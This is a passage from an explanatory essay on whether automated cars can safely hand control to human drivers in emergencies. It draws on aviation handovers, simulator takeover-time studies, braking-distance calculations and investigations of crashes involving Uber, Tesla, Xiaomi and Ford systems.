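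Bainbridge's argument allows that handover can sometimes work. She thought operators could "buy time" with responses they had practised until they were automatic, provided they trained often on a realistic simulator. The crew of Air France 447 had such a response available in principle, but they had not practised it enough in the right conditions for it to come to mind. Bainbridge adds that the most reliable systems may need the most investment in training, because their operators get the least experience of failures.

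She also distinguishes processes by how easily they can stop. She recommends automatic shutdown where it is simple and cheap. An aircraft in flight cannot shut down, so a person or an automatic system has to stabilise it. Where a failure develops within a few seconds, without warning, the response must be automatic. If engineers cannot build a reliable automatic response and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, she says they should not build the process at all.

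### Collision avoidance: the pilot follows an instruction

Two aircraft on a collision course leave little time for a diagnosis. Airliners therefore carry a *traffic alert and collision avoidance system*, or TCAS, which tracks nearby aircraft through their radio transponders. It first issues a *traffic advisory*, which draws the pilots' attention to the other aircraft. If the danger grows, it issues a *resolution advisory*, an instruction such as "climb" or "descend". When both aircraft have the system, the two units coordinate, so that one crew is told to climb and the other to descend. The pilots still move the controls, but the software has chosen the manoeuvre. (On some newer Airbus aircraft the autopilot can fly it too.)

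This works only if both crews obey. On 1 July 2002 a Boeing 757 cargo aircraft and a Tupolev 154 passenger aircraft were converging over Überlingen in southern Germany. According to the FAA's *Tupolev TU154M and Boeing 757-200*, the Tupolev carried 60 passengers and nine crew, and the Boeing carried two pilots. A controller in Zurich was responsible for both aircraft but noticed the conflict too late. He told the Tupolev's crew to descend. The Tupolev's TCAS then signalled a climb, and the Boeing's signalled a descent.

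According to the German BFU's *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), the Boeing's pilots received a TCAS traffic advisory 50 seconds before the collision and a TCAS instruction to descend 36 seconds before it. They switched off the autopilot and began to descend about two seconds after the instruction. They descended faster when TCAS issued an instruction to do so 14 seconds after the first. The Tupolev's crew kept following the controller and descended as well. The aircraft collided at 34,890 feet, and all 71 people on board the two aircraft died.

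The investigators attributed the collision to more than the crew's failure to obey TCAS. The international and national rules on TCAS, and the instructions from manufacturers and airlines, were incomplete and partly contradictory. According to MiGFlug's *Überlingen*, an aviation blog article, the system's guide for pilots described it as a "back-up" to air traffic control, which a reader could take to mean that the controller's instructions took priority. The Swiss air navigation company had also tolerated for years that one controller worked at night while the other rested.

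According to FlightGlobal, the BFU stressed that the system allows only one procedure after a resolution advisory, which is to follow it, even against an instruction from air traffic control. MiGFlug reports that the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN body for aviation, changed its rules in November 2003 so that the advisory takes precedence.

Aviation authorities thus decided that two professional pilots with half a minute left should carry out a choice that engineers had made in advance. That counts against the idea that a last-second decision is better because a human makes it. However, TCAS does not choose between victims. Both aircraft are safer if both crews obey, so the case offers little guidance on what software should do when protecting one person endangers another.

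### When the aircraft takes control from the pilot

Fighter pilots can lose consciousness in a hard turn, when blood drains from the brain, or fly into the ground while concentrating on a target. An unconscious pilot cannot follow an instruction to pull up. In 2014 the US Air Force began fitting its F-16s with an automatic ground-collision avoidance system, which compares the aircraft's projected path with a digital map of the terrain. When only an immediate pull-up would avoid a crash, the system takes control, rolls the wings level and climbs, then returns control to the pilot.

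The engineers had to avoid interrupting pilots who were flying low on purpose, so they designed the system to act later than an alert pilot would and to let the pilot override it. The pilot is in charge for most of the flight, and the software acts only once the pilot has apparently failed to.

Emergency autoland does the same job over a longer period. Garmin, an American maker of aircraft electronics, sells a system that can land a small aircraft if the pilot is incapacitated. Walsh (2026), in *Garmin Autoland Tops 2,500 Aircraft*, says that it was first certified in 2020 and that more than 15 aircraft models now offer it. A passenger can start it by pressing a button. It can also start by itself if the pilot stops interacting with the aircraft or the cabin loses pressure. The system then chooses an airport, announces the emergency by radio, lowers the landing gear, lands, brakes and shuts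 down the engines.

Garmin's Emergency Autoland was first used in a real emergency on 20 December 2025, according to AIN's *King Air B200 Lands Safely after Garmin Emergency Autoland Activation* (2025). A twin-engine King Air was climbing through 23,000 feet after leaving Aspen, Colorado, when the cabin suddenly lost pressure. The two pilots, who had no passengers, put on oxygen masks. The system engaged automatically, selected an airport near Denver, and broadcast that there was "pilot incapacitation" and that it would land in 19 minutes. Controllers held other traffic and closed the airport, and the aircraft landed safely.

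Both pilots were conscious. The aircraft's operator said they deliberately left the system on because they were in cloud over mountains, ice was forming on the aircraft and they did not know why the cabin had lost pressure. They watched the system and were ready to take over. Early news coverage repeated the automated message about incapacitation, and ABC News' *Small plane lands itself safely with Autoland system in 1st use* (2025) carries a correction. So in the one emergency on record, two qualified pilots could have taken back control and judged it safer not to.

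One success is weak evidence that the system is reliable, and the explanation of the pilots' reasoning comes from their employer. *More Than 2,500 Aircraft Now Equipped With Garmin Autoland* (Daleo, 2026) still counted only this one real-world activation in October 2026. ABC News reports that the system does not work if the aircraft has mechanical problems, has run out of fuel or has jammed controls. An automatic fallback can therefore also meet a situation it cannot resolve, and when autoland does, there will often be nobody on board who is able to fly.

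### How far the comparison with cars holds

The most obvious difference between aircraft and car handovers is time. After the autopilot disconnected, the crew of Air France 447 had 46 seconds before the continuous stall warning and more than four minutes before impact. The driver of a Level 3 car may have only ten seconds. Pilots do not always have much longer. In February 2009, a Colgan Air turboprop was approaching Buffalo, New York, when a stall warning sounded and the autopilot disconnected. The captain pulled the nose up instead of lowering it, and the aircraft hit the ground less than half a minute later. The BEA lists the crash among other recent accidents in which crews stalled their aircraft. A handover close to the ground is probably a better comparison for a car than a handover in cruise.

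Pilots have longer to take over in cruise than drivers do on the road because there is little nearby to hit. Although an airliner at Mach 0.8 covers about 2.4 kilometres in ten seconds, far more than any car, controllers normally keep it at least 1,000 feet above or below other traffic, or several nautical miles away from it. A crew can therefore drift off course or lose a few hundred feet while working out what happened. A driver in a motorway lane has perhaps a metre on each side, so a similar error would put her into the next lane.

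Then there are the people who take over. An airliner normally has two pilots, who hold professional licences and return to the simulator regularly. They sit at the controls and are supposed to be following the flight. The driver of a Level 3 car may be alone, may have passed her only driving test thirty years ago and is allowed to be reading. It would be too quick to conclude that she must do worse than the Air France copilots. Steering a working car along a motorway is much easier than recovering a stalled airliner at night. She also probably drives by hand every day, because a system that works only in traffic jams leaves her most of the driving. Bainbridge's point about fading skill therefore applies less to her than to an airline pilot. Her point about awareness applies more, since the driver with a book has no picture of the traffic at all. (Experiments have measured how long drivers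 need to build one.)

Pilots can also ask air traffic control for help. In Colorado, controllers cleared the area around an aircraft whose crew they could barely hear. Nobody clears the motorway for a car in trouble, and a remote assistant has no authority over other vehicles. Outside help can also produce contradictory orders, as it did at Überlingen, so a car with both a driver and a remote assistant would need a rule about whom to obey.

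Unlike an aircraft in flight, a car can stop. In Bainbridge's terms, a car's failures may develop within seconds, like those of a nuclear reactor, but shutting it down often has fairly minor consequences. An autopilot that loses its airspeed readings in mid-ocean must hand the aircraft to someone, whereas a car that can no longer detect the lane markings can slow down and stop. Car designers therefore have less need for a human fallback than aircraft designers do, and less justification for depending on one.

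The autopilot analogy supports handing over control when the system can't interpret its data reliably, the vehicle is stable and the human has time to look around. Even then, surprise and unclear displays can keep trained pilots from taking over successfully. The analogy does not support a handover in the last seconds before a collision, when aircraft systems either give the pilot exact instructions or, in some aircraft, carry out the maneuver automatically.

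## Whether a driver can take over in the time available

The copilots of Air France 447 took the controls within seconds but never worked out what the aircraft was doing. A driver could have the same trouble and much less time to recover. Since the early 2010s, engineers and psychologists have run well over a hundred studies of how drivers take over from automation, mostly in driving simulators. They let people read, talk or do a memory task while the car drives itself, then sound an alert and observe how they respond.

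### Takeover time, time budget and takeover quality

*Takeover time* runs from the takeover request to the driver's first deliberate control input. In most experiments, the time budget is how long the car would take to hit an obstacle if it kept its speed and lane. A driver who uses three seconds of a seven-second budget has four seconds left to steer around the obstacle or stop. Researchers call this remainder the *takeover buffer*.

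Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2026), in *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, reviewed 100 articles and found that some researchers stop timing a takeover when the driver puts a hand back on the wheel, and others when the driver first steers or brakes on purpose. Liang and colleagues use the later moment, which is usually identified by a steering angle of more than two degrees or a brake pedal pressed more than a tenth of the way down.

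*Takeover quality* is how well the driver drives after taking over. Researchers measure how close the car came to a collision, how hard the driver braked, how sharply she steered and whether she hit anything. Liang and colleagues found 38 such indicators and no agreed standard. The indicators can conflict. A driver who brakes violently may stay far from the obstacle ahead, which counts as good, but frighten herself and the driver behind.

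How quickly drivers put their hands back on the wheel is a poor measure of how well they take over, because the movement is almost a reflex. *Highly automated driving* (Schnebelen, Mars and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment in which a harder secondary task did not delay this movement but did make drivers perform worse afterwards. A driver who has been reading can have her hands on the wheel before she knows which lanes are occupied, how fast the car behind is approaching or why the alert sounded. Psychologists call this knowledge *situation awareness*, which includes seeing what is around the car, understanding it and anticipating what will happen next.

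### How long drivers take

*Take over!* (2013), by Gold, Damböck and colleagues, reports one of the founding experiments. Inattentive drivers in a moving-base simulator at 120 km/h had either five or seven seconds to take over, and were compared with people who had been driving manually throughout. Drivers given five seconds took over after 2.1 seconds on average, and those given seven took over after 2.9. With less time, drivers decided and reacted faster but, Gold's team reported, generally worse. Many later researchers adopted seven seconds as a standard, although the team had observed that drivers still had low situation awareness with that much time.

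In a 2017 study by Eriksson and Stanton, drivers took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds to take back control when nothing was urgent, according to Wang and Zhou (2026) in *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving*. Most were fairly quick and a few were very slow. *Rolling out the red (and green) carpet*, by Eriksson, Petermeijer and colleagues, cites a review in which drivers without time pressure took a median of 2.1 to 3.5 seconds longer than drivers under pressure. The review warned against designing for the average driver, because that excludes a large part of the driving population.

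Zhang and colleagues pooled 129 studies in a 2019 meta-analysis. The studies' mean takeover times ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds and averaged 2.72 seconds. Because each mean covers a group of drivers, individual times must have varied even more.

Liang and colleagues identified 23 factors that affect takeover time, and traffic is one of the clearest. In an experiment by Körber and colleagues, young drivers with nothing else to do took 2.58 seconds on an almost empty road and 3.52 seconds in dense traffic. In an experiment by Li and colleagues, drivers were reading when the request came, in light traffic and without urgency. Younger drivers took 3.61 seconds on average and older drivers took 4.33 seconds. Körber's team found no significant difference between age groups, so the effect of age is uncertain. Drivers also take over faster in an emergency, when they are not holding a device,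 and when they have practised.

Drivers also take over more slowly when they have a longer time budget. In a study by Wu and colleagues, drivers took over after an average of 2.07 seconds when they had three seconds, and 3.47 seconds when they had eleven. *Adaptive Bounded-Rationality Modeling of Early-Stage Takeover in Shared-Control Driving* (2026) cites earlier research that found each extra second of warning adds about 0.2 to 0.3 seconds to takeover time. The driver therefore still has most of the added time after taking over, which is a reason to favour longer budgets.

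The average of 2.72 seconds is well under the ten seconds that UN Regulation 157 requires, but it measures only the time to the driver's first deliberate movement. Researchers recommend much longer time budgets, from five to fifteen seconds. When Liang and colleagues subtracted the takeover times from these budgets, they got an average buffer of six seconds, so drivers apparently need about twice as long to deal with the situation as they do to start responding.

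### Steering before seeing the other cars

Schnebelen's team tested takeovers in which the obvious response is dangerous. Their simulated car followed another at 110 km/h in the right-hand lane while the driver read a text on a side screen for about six minutes. The car in front then moved left, revealing a stationary vehicle eight seconds ahead, and the takeover request sounded. Two faster cars were approaching in the left-hand lane. The driver could see both in the mirror at first, but after three seconds the nearer one was in her blind spot.

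Of the 113 drivers in the analysis, 50 crashed, mostly into the first of the fast cars. Of the 63 who did not, 41 stopped or slowed considerably and changed lanes after both cars had passed, and 22 merged between them. Afterwards the researchers showed all the drivers a partial picture of the scene and asked them to add the vehicles they had seen. Those who had avoided a crash placed more vehicles correctly. The difference was modest, and a crash may itself disturb memory of what came before it, but the result fits the idea that many of those who crashed had steered into a lane they had not properly checked.

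The researchers chose a scenario that they expected to split the group roughly in half, so the 44 per cent crash rate doesn't show how often drivers would crash on ordinary roads. The kind of mistake they made is more informative. Many drivers swerved away from an obstacle they could have stopped for and hit a third party, without having chosen to put that person at risk. They had eight seconds at 110 km/h, which is about 244 metres. A driver who did nothing for the first three seconds could still have stopped in time by braking at about 3 metres per second squared, which is firm but far from an emergency stop.

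On real roads, drivers who are already supervising the car also need a moment to bring a situation under control. Wang and Zhou collected 16,446 recordings of drivers taking over from Level 2 systems and looked closely at 2,031 in which the car was still closing on the vehicle ahead when the system disengaged. They measured the danger by *time-to-collision*, the time until impact if both vehicles keep their present speeds. In 78.5 per cent of these cases, the lowest time-to-collision was shorter in the five seconds after the handover than in the five seconds before it. When drivers braked, the average time-to-collision kept falling until about 1.2 seconds after the system disengaged.

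Many of the drivers presumably took over because they saw the danger growing, so this does not mean that they caused it. The car had not asked them to take over. About two-thirds of those who braked or steered had begun to do so before the system disengaged. Even someone who is watching the road needs time to slow a car down. In the recordings, the median driver took about two seconds after disengagement to stop closing on the vehicle ahead or get back to the earlier margin, and about a quarter took more than five.

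### Two experiments with different hazards and mental loads

Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2025), in *Adaptive Time Budgets for Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transition*, studied how much time drivers want. They tested 57 people aged 18 to 72 in a simulator at Delft University of Technology. The car drove itself at 100 km/h along a two-lane motorway and requested a takeover seven seconds before it would reach a crash in its lane. The driver had to move left, pass the crash and return to the right-hand lane.

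Each driver did this nine times, in three densities of traffic and with three versions of a memory task. In the task, called an n-back task, a blue box moved around a screen, and the driver pressed a button when the box was in the same place as it had been one or two steps earlier. (The easiest version made almost no demand on memory.)

No drivers crashed, but in denser traffic they came closer to a collision, braked harder and steered more sharply. Harder memory tasks also brought them closer to a collision but did not significantly change their braking or steering. Most drivers wanted more than seven seconds to take over. The time they wanted was about 6.1 seconds plus 0.86 times their takeover time, so a driver who took over after five seconds would have wanted about 10.4 seconds.

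Liang and colleagues conclude that a buffer of five to six seconds is best for safety and comfort. The experiment's design weakens this conclusion, because every driver had the same seven-second budget. A driver could have a buffer of five or six seconds only by taking over within one or two. People who respond that fast may be better drivers, or may have had a better view of the traffic. To find out whether a longer buffer helps slow drivers, the researchers would have to give them more time.

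In *When Context Dominates*, Azimi, Hakiminejad and colleagues (2026) varied both the hazard and what drivers were doing before the request to take over. The hazard was either a crashed car standing in the left lane or a pedestrian who walked into the road and stopped there. Before the request, drivers were doing nothing, having a conversation or doing an auditory memory task. Each of the 38 drivers, whose average age was 28, went through all six combinations.

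The hazard mattered much more than the task. From their first control input, drivers needed about 15 seconds to deal with the pedestrian and about 8.6 seconds to deal with the crashed car. With the pedestrian they also braked harder and varied their speed more. The conversation and the memory task made no significant difference to how long the manoeuvre took. (These durations begin where takeover time ends, so they cannot be compared with the 2.72 seconds of the meta-analysis.)

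Taking longer is not necessarily worse, because stopping for a pedestrian naturally takes longer than changing lanes around a wreck. The drivers' eyes were free during both tasks, so the result gives little reassurance about a driver who has been reading and must first find out what is on the road. It does suggest that a moving person takes more handling than a stationary obstacle, and moral dilemmas usually involve people.

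### What simulator studies leave out

People in these experiments know that a takeover request will come. In Delft they had practised for ten minutes, and each request came 30 to 60 seconds after the car started driving itself. A commuter who has used a Level 3 system for a year may have sat reading in hundreds of traffic jams without getting an urgent request. Bainbridge's point that people who watch a reliable machine get the least experience of its failures applies much more to this commuter than to the volunteers.

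Studies usually test people who are awake, and many use young volunteers. In an experiment by Feldhütter and colleagues, cited by Liang and colleagues, fatigued drivers given five seconds to take over braked harder, chose worse paths and had a higher risk of crashing than alert ones. Only a few researchers have tested people who had been asleep. In *The arousal paradox in critical task performance in automated driving*, participants could sleep in a seat that reclined to 45 degrees. The system then raised the seat and gave them 30 seconds to take over, three times the minimum under Regulation 157.

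Researchers also discard some of the worst performances. Schnebelen's team excluded five of their 118 participants because of technical problems or improper takeovers, such as losing control of the car or not responding at all. Azimi's team dropped trials in which they could find no control input. These exclusions make sense in a study of how people manoeuvre, but a driver who never responds is an important result when studying whether the human fallback works.

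Simulators could also make takeovers look slower than they would be on the road, because nobody in a simulator can get hurt and people may react less urgently. Four manufacturers reported 1,143 takeovers in real cars, with an overall average time of 1.14 seconds and averages for each manufacturer between 0.83 and 3.10 seconds. But manufacturers' test cars usually carry trained drivers who watch the road, so the difference from simulator results may be due more to the drivers than to the simulators.

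### Comparing takeover time with braking distance

A car travelling at speed *v* and braking at a constant rate *a* needs a distance of *v*²/2*a* to stop. At unchanged speed it would cover that distance in *v*/2*a* seconds, so the driver or the system must start braking at least that long before the car would hit a stationary obstacle. The table uses *a* = 5 metres per second squared, which is also the threshold Regulation 157 uses to define an imminent collision.

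| Speed | Braking must begin at this distance | The same distance in seconds, at unchanged speed | Distance covered in ten seconds | Latest moment to start braking after a ten-second request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 km/h | 28 m | 1.7 s | 167 m | 8.3 s |
| 100 km/h | 77 m | 2.8 s | 278 m | 7.2 s |
| 130 km/h | 130 m | 3.6 s | 361 m | 6.4 s |

If drivers really have ten seconds, the average driver has enough time. At 130 km/h, she takes over after 2.7 seconds and has another 3.7 seconds to look around before she must brake. Somebody who needs 4.3 seconds to take over, like the older readers in Li's experiment, has about two seconds to look around. The slowest drivers take over too late to stop with moderate braking, although they could still stop if they braked harder. With seven seconds at the same speed, the average driver has only 0.7 seconds to look around.

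A moral dilemma arises much later than this, because a car that can still stop does not have to hit anyone. On a dry road, a car can brake at about 8 metres per second squared, so braking can prevent a crash with a stationary obstacle unless the obstacle is less than 82 metres away at 130 km/h, or 17 metres away at 60 km/h. Without braking, the car would cover those distances in 2.3 seconds and 1.0 second.

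If the system asked for help at that point, the car would hit the obstacle before the average driver had moved the controls. Hard braking slightly lengthens the time before impact. At 130 km/h, that time can reach about 4.5 seconds, but only if the car nearly stops and the impact is slight. At 60 km/h, it is two seconds at most, still less than the average takeover time.

In the earlier example, with a steel beam in the lane and a motorcyclist in the next one, the driver would also have to notice both, work out that she could not stop, compare the likely injuries and decide what to do before moving the controls. None of the experiments described here asked drivers to do anything like this, so the time it would add is unknown. The whole task must take at least as long as seeing who is there, which Schnebelen's drivers often failed to do in eight seconds. *Post-Takeover Proficiency in Conditionally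 Automated Driving* cites work by Tan and Zhang in which drivers' situation awareness was best with 16 to 30 seconds of warning. At 130 km/h a car covers 580 to 1,080 metres in that time.

This creates a problem for the proposal that better alerts or quicker driver reactions would not solve. If the system detects a stationary obstacle early enough for a driver to take over and think, the car also has time to stop. At 130 km/h, it can stop by braking at only 1.8 metres per second squared with ten seconds' notice, or 2.6 with seven. If the obstacle appears too late for the car to stop, there is generally too little time for anyone to take over and make a considered choice.

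#### What the calculation leaves out

Obstacles often move, which changes the time available. When a car at 130 km/h catches up with a lorry at 80 km/h, it only has to lose the difference of 50 km/h, so braking at 5 metres per second squared can begin as late as 19 metres behind the lorry. Oncoming traffic shortens the time available, as does a vehicle that brakes hard in front. A pedestrian may step out at any distance, so the time budget then depends on when she becomes visible, and designers cannot choose it.

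Braking also takes time to build up. If the system needs half a second to recognise an object and apply the brakes, the car covers another 18 metres at 130 km/h. A driver also needs time to press the pedal further after the takeover time, which ends with the first slight pressure.

A bend, the crest of a hill or a lorry may hide the road ahead. Even on a straight and empty road, a car at 130 km/h takes 4.2 seconds to cover the 150 metres of sensor range that Regulation 157 requires. If the system first detects a fallen load at that distance, it must start braking at 5 metres per second squared within about half a second to stop before reaching it.

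Finally, a car at high speed can often swerve around an obstacle that it is too close to stop for. The calculation does not include this option, but it helps the case for handover very little, because a late swerve has to begin even closer to the obstacle than braking, and the driver must already know that the next lane is empty.

### Earlier warnings, adaptive budgets and braking during the handover

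A defender of handover can reply that these figures describe a badly designed system. A good one would warn the driver sooner, keep track of whether she is ready, adjust the time allowed to suit her, and slow the car while she takes over.

Earlier warnings work where the car knows what is coming. A map can show an exit or long-term roadworks several kilometres ahead, which can give the driver a minute if she needs it. In a study by Yin and Pan, older people preferred 45 seconds' warning to 15. However, drivers may mistake an early request for a false alarm if nothing seems to be happening. Some designers therefore use two signals, one to get ready and another to act. Liang and colleagues cite an experiment in which drivers did well with seven seconds between the two signals but went back to what they had been doing when the interval was nine seconds.

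The car must also detect the problem in time. *Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles Based on Accident Scenarios*, a report on tests with real vehicles, describes two cars that reached the limits of their steering systems and drifted out of their lanes. One requested a takeover 0.56 seconds before leaving its lane, and the other 0.47 seconds before. A driver relying on the alert could not have responded in time. A Level 3 car must give more warning, but it too can only react to a problem it has detected.

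A car could use driver monitoring to set how much time it allows for a takeover. According to Liang and colleagues, sensors in the wheel and pedals give reliable evidence of whether a driver is physically ready to act. They consider measures of her mental state, such as heart-rate tracking, promising but unproven. A camera can detect that she is looking at a book, but not how absorbed she is in it.

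An *adaptive time budget* uses such information to predict the driver's takeover time, then adds a buffer. Under the rule from the Delft experiment, the buffer is 6.35 seconds if the predicted time is three seconds or less, and 5.3 seconds if it is longer. An alert driver with a predicted time of two seconds would get 8.35 seconds, and a distracted driver with a predicted time of six seconds would get 11.3.

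The average gap between the time offered and the time drivers wanted was 13 per cent smaller with the rule than with a fixed seven seconds. That is a small improvement, and the researchers apparently tested the rule on the same drivers whose preferences they had used to build it. No driver has yet tried the changing budgets in that simulator. A system that adapts to each driver might still prevent crashes that a fixed budget does not, but the experiment measured preferences, not crashes.

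Liang and colleagues say their method is mainly for situations that are not time-critical. If another car suddenly cuts in, the system has to request a takeover or act at once. An adaptive system can choose when to request a takeover for a motorway exit, but it cannot give a driver eleven seconds to respond to a hazard three seconds away.

Braking during the handover is the most effective of these measures. A car that would reach an obstacle in ten seconds at constant speed takes twenty if it brakes evenly to a stop just before it. The driver can use this time to look around, and if she never responds, the car still stops. Automatic braking would probably have saved most of Schnebelen's drivers, whose simulated car left the braking to them. But once the car has stopped, the driver no longer has to decide whom to hit and only needs to work out how to get past the obstacle.

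Together these measures make handover a reasonable answer to situations that the car can predict many seconds ahead, such as roadworks, faded lane markings, approaching bad weather, motorway exits and queues that the sensors can detect from far away. They do not help when a load falls from the lorry in front, a car swerves across the lane or a pedestrian steps out from behind a broken-down van.

In a few cases, the car could predict a collision well in advance and still be unable to stop, for example if its brakes failed on a long descent or it was on black ice. At a braking rate of 2 metres per second squared, roughly what a very slippery road allows, a car at 130 km/h needs 326 metres to stop, a distance it would cover in nine seconds at unchanged speed. A driver might then have time to look around and make a choice, but the car would barely respond to her.

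## What crashes during automated driving show about handover

In simulator studies, the driver always gets a takeover request because the researcher has planned it. On public roads, some cars have crashed seconds after a warning and others without one. Investigators have reconstructed several of these crashes from the cars' data, and can often tell when the driver could have seen the hazard, when the system detected it, whether it gave a warning and what the driver did. The reconstructions also allow a rough check on whether anyone had to choose between victims.

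The best-documented crashes involve Level 2 cars or test cars with a paid supervisor at the wheel. They are therefore indirect evidence about Level 3, where the driver is allowed to look away.

### The Uber test car in Tempe, 2018

On the night of 18 March 2018, a 49-year-old woman was pushing a bicycle across a wide road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crossing. A Volvo that Uber had converted into an automated test car was driving itself when it hit her at 63 km/h. She died at the scene. The car's operator had instructions to watch the road, keep her hands just above the steering wheel and take over in an emergency.

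The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, obtained the car's data and the video of the operator. The table is based on the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

| Time before impact | System | Operator |
|---|---|---|
| 6 s | Drives at about 71 km/h | Looks down towards her phone |
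| 5.6 s | Detects the woman by radar and classifies her as a vehicle | Still looking down |
| 5.2 to 2.5 s | Switches between "vehicle", "other" and "bicycle"; predicts that she will stand still or move along the next lane | Still looking down |
| 1.5 s | Finds an unknown object partly in its lane and plans to steer around it | Still looking down |
| 1.2 s | Finds a bicycle in its path, detects an emergency and suppresses braking for one second | Looks up at about 1 s |
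| 0.2 s | Sounds an alert and plans a gradual slowdown | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 s | Switches off because the operator has steered | Steers left |

The radar first detected the woman when she was about 110 metres away. The car could have stopped before reaching her by braking at less than 2 metres per second squared, about as hard as a driver brakes for a traffic light. But Uber's engineers had not designed the system to account for pedestrians crossing the road away from a crossing. Whenever the system changed its classification of her, it discarded its record of where she had been, so it never predicted that she would keep walking into the car's lane.

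Uber had added the one-second pause because it feared that false alarms would make the car brake violently. During the pause, the system was supposed to check the hazard while the operator took over, but it did not alert her that the pause had begun. Once the pause ended, the system was designed to brake hard only if this could still prevent the collision, not to make an impact less severe. By a rough calculation that ignores the time brakes need to build up force, braking at the system's limit of 7 metres per second squared from the start of the pause would have cut the impact speed to about 28 km/h.

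This crash was close to an extreme version of the proposal to hand emergencies to a human. The software did not act at the critical moment, and the human received an alert a fifth of a second before impact.

The operator had been streaming a television show on her phone and spent about a third of the driving time looking down. According to the NTSB, she would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its severity if she had been attentive. The board named her failure to monitor the road as the probable cause and listed Uber's poor oversight of its operators among the contributing factors. In 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years' probation.

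The automatic emergency braking that Volvo had fitted to the car might have done better than either of them. Uber's system disabled it whenever the car drove itself, partly because the two sets of radar could interfere with each other. Volvo later simulated twenty variations of the woman's movements. Emergency braking avoided the collision in seventeen and reduced the impact speed to less than 16 km/h in the other three. The simulation assumed perfect sensors, and Volvo was testing its own system, so the results probably show the braking at its best.

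Nothing in the timeline suggests a moral dilemma. The car could have slowed early without endangering anyone, and even 1.5 seconds before impact the system had a plan for steering around the woman. The system failed because it did not predict her path.

### The US investigation of Tesla Autopilot, 2021–2024

The US road safety agency, NHTSA, examined hundreds of crashes involving Tesla's Autopilot, a Level 2 system. It opened its investigation on 13 August 2021, according to NHTSA's *PE21-020 Upgrade to EA22-002 Detailed Summary*. The agency first focused on a series of crashes at scenes where emergency services were already at work.

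Fortune (2022) reported from the agency's documents that, in the cases with video, a driver should have been able to see the emergency vehicles an average of eight seconds before impact. Autopilot switched off, on average, less than one second before the crash. Whatever the reason, that was too late to work as a handover. UN Regulation 157 forbids a Level 3 system from switching off at such a moment, but it does not apply to a Level 2 system on American roads.

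NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) reports a review of 956 crashes in which Autopilot was initially alleged to have been in use. The agency excluded 377 of them because another vehicle was at fault, the evidence was inconclusive, or Autopilot was not fully engaged or had nothing to do with the crash. In 211 of the remaining crashes, the front of the Tesla hit a vehicle, person or object in its path. Fourteen people died in those 211 crashes.

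For 109 of the frontal crashes, investigators could measure how long the hazard would have been visible to an attentive driver. It was visible for at least ten seconds in 19 crashes, for five to ten seconds in 40, for two to five seconds in 42, and for less than two seconds in only eight. In a separate count of 135 incidents, 82 per cent of drivers either did not brake or braked less than a second before impact.

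The agency did not examine moral dilemmas, but its figures are relevant to them. A car at 100 km/h covers 56 metres in two seconds and needs only 48 to stop under hard braking. In 101 of the 109 crashes, the hazard was therefore visible for long enough that a car at that speed could have stopped for a stationary obstacle if it had braked hard at once. A human driver with two seconds' warning could not have stopped in time, because she would first have had to react. A car that can still stop does not have to choose whom to hit, so any dilemmas in the sample were most likely among the eight crashes with the shortest warning.

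Some drivers also took back the steering, apparently without noticing. Turning the wheel with enough force switched off Autopilot's steering but left its speed control running. In the detailed part of its analysis, NHTSA found 55 crashes in which the driver seemed to have done this by accident. The car kept its speed with nobody steering, and in 43 of these cases it crashed less than five seconds later. Autopilot also resisted a driver's small steering corrections, while the other makers' systems that the agency tested let the driver steer and then resumed. A driver who gets used to leaving the wheel alone is probably less ready to take it in an emergency.

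Tesla issued a recall in December 2023 after concluding that Autopilot's controls might not be enough to keep drivers supervising it. NHTSA found that the drivers in these crashes had met Tesla's requirements for showing that they were engaged but still weren't attentive enough.

### The Xiaomi crash in Anhui, March 2025

Even an attentive driver may regain control too late. On 29 March 2025, a Xiaomi SU7 was travelling at 116 km/h on an expressway in Anhui province, China, with its assisted-driving mode on. It reached a section with roadworks and hit a concrete barrier, killing three university students.

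CarNewsChina's *First fatal accident involving Xiaomi SU7 claims three lives on Chinese highway* (2025) reproduces Xiaomi's log. Driver assistance had been on for about 17 minutes, and the car had issued one mild warning about distraction and another about hands off the wheel. At 22:44:24 it warned of an obstacle ahead and requested deceleration. One second later the driver took over, turned the wheel about 22 degrees to the left and pressed the brake pedal 31 per cent of the way down. A second after that, the pedal was at 38 per cent and the wheel was almost straight. The car hit the barrier between 22:44:26 and 22:44:28, at about 97 km/h according to SpaceDaily.

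The driver had between two and four seconds from warning to impact, according to these timestamps. TechNode's *Five key facts about a dramatic Xiaomi EV crash that kills three* (2025) puts the interval at no more than three seconds and compares it with Chinese government guidelines that suggest at least ten seconds between a warning and the driver's return to control.

The driver responded in about one second, far faster than the average of 2.72 seconds in the simulator studies, and then braked only partially while steering one way and back. The driver may have been trying to understand the scene while controlling the car, but the log is not enough to confirm this. The car was probably 60 to 120 metres from the barrier when the warning came, and at 116 km/h it needed about 65 metres to stop under hard braking. If the system had braked as hard as it could from that moment, it might have stopped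 the car and would at least have made the impact much slower.

Roadworks are a standard example of a situation that confuses automated cars, and nobody had to choose between victims. Handover should have worked well here, so the crash is evidence against it. However, the timings come from Xiaomi itself. Shen, writing for the Chinese news site Jiemian, reported that the authorities in Tongling had set up a special team to investigate.

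### Two Ford BlueCruise crashes in 2024

BlueCruise, Ford's Level 2 system for hands-free driving on selected motorways, uses a camera to track the driver's eyes. In early 2024, two Ford Mustang Mach-Es using BlueCruise ran into stationary cars at night, killing three people. The NTSB found in *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026) that neither the drivers nor the cars braked or steered before impact.

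In San Antonio, Texas, a Ford travelling at 120 km/h hit a Honda that had stopped in the middle lane of a lit and nearly empty motorway. The Ford's driver had a clear line of sight to the Honda for about 12 seconds, but he was looking for directions to a charging station on the car's central screen. The system prompted him to look at the road 29 seconds and 8 seconds before the crash. He glanced at the road three times in the last five seconds, the last time for a fifth of a second. The system still classified him as attentive because each glance reset its timer, which UN Regulation 171 also allows.

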